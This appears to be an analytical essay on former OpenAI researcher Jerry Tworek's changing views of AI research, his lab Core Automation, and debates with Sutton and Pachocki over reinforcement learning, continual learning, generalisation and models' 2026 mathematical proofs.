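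Tworek's criticisms are in some tension. Google caught up largely by using the methods that he thought the labs relied on too much, and he admired Anthropic for its focus and execution, with fewer people and less computing power. OpenAI may have been both too slow and too narrow, but a company in that position might well try to speed up by concentrating even more on familiar methods, which would make it narrower.

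### Whether the two accounts conflict

Most of what Tworek said in January is consistent with what he had told Turck. The arrangement he praised in October would by itself have made some research hard to do. A researcher could know about every project at the company and still be unable to get the computing power for his own, and freedom within the three or four main projects would do little to help him pursue an idea outside them.

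The two accounts are harder to reconcile on co-operation between teams. In October, he described OpenAI as avoiding silos, but in January he said that teams worked in them. He may have meant in October that teams shared information, and in January that they had separate responsibilities. Even so, this weakens his original argument for openness. If sharing information is meant to help researchers choose the right work, it is less valuable when their place in the organisation already determines what they work on.

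Circumstances also changed between the interviews. Google released Gemini 3 in November, Altman then declared a code red, and OpenAI may have become more restrictive in those weeks. But the Financial Times's sources described refusals over several months, so some of them could have happened before Tworek spoke to Turck.

His position had changed as well. In October he was an OpenAI executive with good reason to emphasise his employer's strengths. In January he was explaining why he had left, and within months he was raising money for a company whose appeal depended partly on the large labs' neglect of certain ideas. Neither account is neutral, so the most reliable parts are those that OpenAI's remaining leaders also describe, such as the few main bets, the competition for computing power and the preference for methods that scale. Tworek came to see these as an obstacle, though the remaining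 leaders consider them discipline.

### Core Automation

Tworek launched his own lab, Core Automation, in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, he wants it to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", with small teams and AI agents doing work that once took whole organisations. It aims to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and RL, and architectures that scale better than transformers.

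The Decoder also quotes him, without context, as saying that deep learning research "is done". Taken literally, this would be an odd belief for someone starting a lab to find new learning algorithms. He may have meant that there is little left to discover about familiar methods, or that people will soon stop doing the research by hand.

His co-founders include Joanne Jang, another former OpenAI executive, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Business Insider's *New AI lab Core Automation 'nerdsniped' researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind* reported on the lab's other hires. ("Nerdsniping" means catching someone's attention with a problem too interesting to ignore.) Tworek had told Core Memory that researchers who change companies rarely have the same impact again, because so much depends on the culture around them.

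The company began looking for money within weeks of its incorporation. AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, citing The Information, put its target at $500 million to $1 billion. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that it raised $100 million, at a valuation of $1 billion, from investors including Nvidia. By May it was discussing another $300–500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, although it had no product or revenue. In August, Axios (2026) found a securities filing in which it sought up to $500 million, though the amount it received may differ.

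Core Automation differs from the other labs more in its methods than in its goal. OpenAI also wants to automate research, and Pachocki said in April that it still aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Core Automation is betting that different algorithms will reach that goal sooner or go beyond it.

Automation would ease one of the problems Tworek had at OpenAI, because a team with good agents needs fewer people to try an unusual idea. The team would still need computing power and someone to judge the results. In an interview that summer, summarised in AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, he said that verification becomes the hard part once agents produce more ideas and experiments than people can inspect.

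## Whether pre-training plus reinforcement learning leads to AGI

Core Automation's search for new learning algorithms seems to contradict what Tworek told Turck about AGI. According to Kowalski, he said in October 2025 that AGI would certainly need both pre-training and RL, and he rejected the view that pure RL was the only way to reach it. He expected later systems to add complex new components to the existing architectures without overturning them. He was confident that OpenAI was on the right track but would not say when models could improve themselves with little human help.

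OpenAI's history supports this view well. Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before moving to the coding company Cursor, described the early experiments in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025). He said that running RL on quite a small model produced mathematics scores that would otherwise have taken much more pre-training. RL was therefore getting more out of what the model had learned in pre-training, as one would expect if each stage depends on the other.

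Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, went further than Tworek. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argued that transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning are the fundamentals of AGI and that all three are already in place. Tworek's claim that pre-training and RL are necessary is easier to defend, but it would still be wrong if a system could become generally intelligent without first learning from human text.

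### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, thinks AI should learn by trying things, seeing the consequences and adjusting. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), three weeks before Tworek's interview came out, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen if it acts. He argued that an agent also needs a goal, because without one there is no right or wrong thing to say.

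The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a pre-trained model could be a useful starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle. But he said that whenever AI researchers had started from human knowledge, they had become attached to it and lost to methods that made better use of growing computing power. He made the same argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. This history is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the same must happen to language models, which have also improved greatly with more computing power.

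His best example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. This was possible because the rules of these games are complete, so a computer can play millions of games quickly and at little expense, and the winner is always clear. Self-play also gives the program an opponent of its own strength. When two beginners play, one of them usually wins, so the program has successes to learn from at the start. A language model without pre-training would have almost no successes to learn from on a hard problem.

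Games also have a delayed reward, which comes only at the end. Sutton's solution is temporal difference learning, in which the system learns to estimate how well things are going and uses changes in that estimate as feedback. In a simple form, the feedback for a move is:

δ = r + V(next position) − V(current position)

Here r is the immediate reward and V is the estimated chance of winning. Suppose a player captures a knight and V rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The game isn't over, so r is 0 and δ is +0.12, and training can reinforce the capture straight away. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same credit.

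Patel asked how this would work for someone starting a company, who may wait ten years for the reward. Sutton replied that it works the same way, since progress raises the founder's estimate of success. The hard part is learning to make good estimates. A chess program can check its estimates against millions of finished games, but nobody can start a million companies, and no simulator reproduces customers and competitors accurately. Founders rely heavily on what other people have learned, much of which is written down. This is a good reason to begin with human text, and AlphaZero's success in chess does little to weaken it.

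Sutton's approach also has trouble carrying skills over to new tasks. Patel cited the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that DeepMind had to train MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, separately for each game. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to build one agent for all the games. But he also said that no current method is good at getting systems to apply what they learn in one situation to another, and that when deep learning does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

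He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more favorable assessment than "dead end", the phrase in the title of Patel's episode.

### What Tworek changed his mind about

By January 2026 Tworek had moved closer to Sutton. In an interview with the podcast Unsupervised Learning dated 29 January, summarised in *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), he still said that scaling both stages worked predictably, with "basically no limits" to how much a model could improve at what a lab trained it to do. But he thought models probably did not do very well outside their training. Labs dealt with this by finding each model's weaknesses and adding data to fix them in the next one, which he considered powerful but slow.

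Tworek's main complaint was that a model has no way to update its knowledge after it fails. A user can paste in error messages, try another prompt or offer encouragement, but the model soon becomes "hopeless". Intelligence, he said, "works at the problem and probes it until it solves it". He had therefore come to see continual learning as necessary for AGI.

He also said it is hard because deep learning is fragile, and training can go badly wrong unless engineers take great care to keep it stable. People, by contrast, can take in new information all day and rarely become incoherent. He suspected that solving the problem would require experiments at a scale only a few labs could afford, and those labs were busy with RL.

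Tworek gave no year for AGI. He expected a ChatGPT-like moment for robotics in two to three years and for biology in perhaps three to four. He thought widespread automation of work would come over "the coming decades". He also thought society was not taking the prospect seriously enough.

| Topic | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and RL | Both necessary for AGI | Both reliably improve what a lab trains for |
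| What else AGI needs | Further components | Continual learning |
| How to get there | Add to existing architectures | Probably something fundamentally new |
| Timing | No date for self-improving models | No date for AGI, but estimates for robotics and biology |

Tworek had never said that pre-training and RL would be enough, and continual learning could be one of the other components he had allowed for. The clearest change is that he now named a missing ability and said that a model without it could not be AGI. He also seems to have lost confidence that additions to the current approach would provide it, but this is less certain because his October remark about not overturning architectures is known only from Kowalski's paraphrase.

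Taken literally, "hopeless" is too strong, since reasoning models can backtrack within an answer. Tworek's claim is more defensible if he means that the model doesn't retain what it learned from a failure. The failure doesn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so the model may make the same mistake tomorrow.

### Does a model have to change its weights?

Pachocki agrees that continual learning is essential but sees OpenAI's existing methods as the way to reach it. In the interview published by The Transcript Desk, he said that GPT models had always been exciting because they could learn in context, meaning from the text they are given. After seeing a few examples of a task, a model will often do the next one correctly without any change to its weights. Pachocki said that a major purpose of RL is to make models better at this. He thought more ideas were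 needed, but that scaling pre-training and RL had produced the most progress so far.

Suppose a model prepares accounts for a company and discovers that one client reports its figures in thousands. It can note this in a file and read the file before starting work the next day. For a fact like this, notes may be better than retraining, because people can read and correct them.

Skills built up over a long period are harder to put into a model's context. Nair's job at OpenAI was to study how the settings of an RL run affect one another as the run gets larger. He wrote little code and spent a year mostly looking at graphs, and what he learned was in his head. He said that a model would need all of that in its context to do his job, and that missing context now holds models back more than a lack of intelligence does. This partly supports Pachocki, since better tools could record more of what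 an employee sees. But a year of experience may not fit into notes, however long they are. Sutton would have the system store such knowledge in its weights as it works.

Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can damage what it already knows, a serious problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sutton now says it is "totally curable" with methods he and his co-founder Khurram Javed are developing, but they have not yet shown this in a large general-purpose system.

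A limited form of learning after deployment already exists. Nair said that Cursor updates the model behind Tab, its code-completion feature, about every two hours, based on data about how people use it. This shows that a company can keep retraining with ordinary RL on a model's experience, at least for a narrow task. However, the updates improve one model for everyone, which falls short of an assistant that learns a particular job.

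If AGI means matching people across most intellectual work, Tworek is right that it must be able to learn on the job, because people do so in nearly every profession. But a model with fixed weights would meet his requirement in practice if it could use its notes well enough to improve at a job for a year. Nobody has publicly shown that a model can do this across many kinds of work, so the disagreement between Tworek and Pachocki is unresolved.

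### How far trained skills carry over

The less a model can carry over from its training, the more it has to learn after deployment. The interview's main example of such carry-over was programming contests. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). The episode presents this as a success without specific training for the contest, but Tworek says OpenAI had long used programming puzzles as a testbed for RL.

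Both statements can be true. OpenAI may not have prepared the system for the ICPC, but the system already had experience with this kind of problem. A student who has practised on thousands of old contest problems can do well in a contest without special preparation. It is impressive that the system's skill at programming puzzles carried over to new puzzles, but this is little evidence of whether it carries over to maintaining a company's software, where the requirements are vague and a bad decision may cause trouble only months later.

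Nair said that if someone had told him in 2022 that a model would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, he would have assumed that AI was solved and everyone could go on holiday. A model then did win gold, and life went on much as before. Models were still struggling to automate most programming jobs, even though most programmers could not do well in that contest.

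He explained that RL can make a model the best in the world at the tasks it trains on, without much effort, but that the skill doesn't carry over very far. He allowed that it generalises somewhat, in "interesting ways". To address the limited transfer, he proposed adding economically useful tasks to the training, and he joined Cursor partly because he saw a chance to do that there. This gave him a professional stake in the view, but he had also helped build the models he was describing.

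Patel drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He argued that if labs have to design high-quality examples and training environments for each skill, models still lack the central ability to learn that AGI must have. He pointed out that people can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little practice, while a robot's developers may have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach it to fold laundry.

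Pachocki was more hopeful. He said there is a "definite transfer" from mathematical reasoning to AI research and noted that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. That shows the skill transfers in people, which is weak evidence about models. He also argued that even a well-defined mathematical problem becomes open-ended if it takes a year, because nobody can be certain on the first day what to do. A model that learns to judge partial progress on long proofs might therefore get better at judging it elsewhere. Judging partial progress is close to what Sutton wants from V.

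A good test would be to leave an entire field out of a model's RL and measure how much the model improves in that field. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's models because they don't know what the company trains them on. By September 2026, Pachocki was writing in *An Alien Mind* that there was no satisfactory theory of generalisation and that one was unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI.

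### The mathematical results of 2026

Models have done very well at research mathematics, which suggests that they can do more than repeat what they have practised. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a field distant from plane geometry, to find arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number (Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works).

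In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, it holds that waves can become intensely focused only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than at their peak. The proof covers every dimension and also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. The key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The model's proof was ready on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts in this release as a form of raw research data for experts to turn into understanding.

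There appears to be no public account of how OpenAI trained the model that proved local smoothing. The company said the model it used for the Erdős result was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics with more focus but did not prioritize this. Yet he had said in April that mathematics had been the "North Star" for developing reasoning models. A general-purpose model may therefore still have had a lot of practice at proofs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how closely local smoothing resembled what the model that proved it was trained on.

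The proof shows that a model can solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for 35 years. Labs normally keep a model's weights fixed while it works, and if OpenAI did so here, static models can do much more on unfamiliar problems than Tworek's word "hopeless" suggests. It is less clear that they do this by learning from failure. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). With that many agents, repeated attempts can substitute for learning. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, even if no agent learns from the others.

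Other results were far too cheap for this to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to or major progress on ten long-standing problems, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 in total. That figure covers the tokens needed to find the solutions, so it may leave out problems on which the model failed. But at about $200 each, the successful attempts were not huge searches. The commentator Zvi noted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that existing models could also solve at least one of the ten once people asked them to, so the main obstacle for some problems may have been that nobody had tried a model on them.

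Mathematics also shares some of the advantages of chess. A model can try as many arguments as it likes without harming anyone, and Lean can check whether they are valid. Sutton had said before any of these results that mathematics was different from the physical world, because one can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions from experience. So the 2026 proofs don't refute him, though they are strong evidence that language models can discover new things. They also don't settle the harder cases Tworek mentioned in January, writing a good book and starting a company, where the feedback may take years and still be ambiguous.

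Static models might still lead to AGI without being AGI themselves, if they become good enough at research to invent a system that learns continually. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's internal results made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. AI research is promising for this because researchers can measure many of its results. But Pachocki warned that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Researchers can test a more efficient training method in a single run, but they might have to watch a continual learner for months to know whether it keeps improving.
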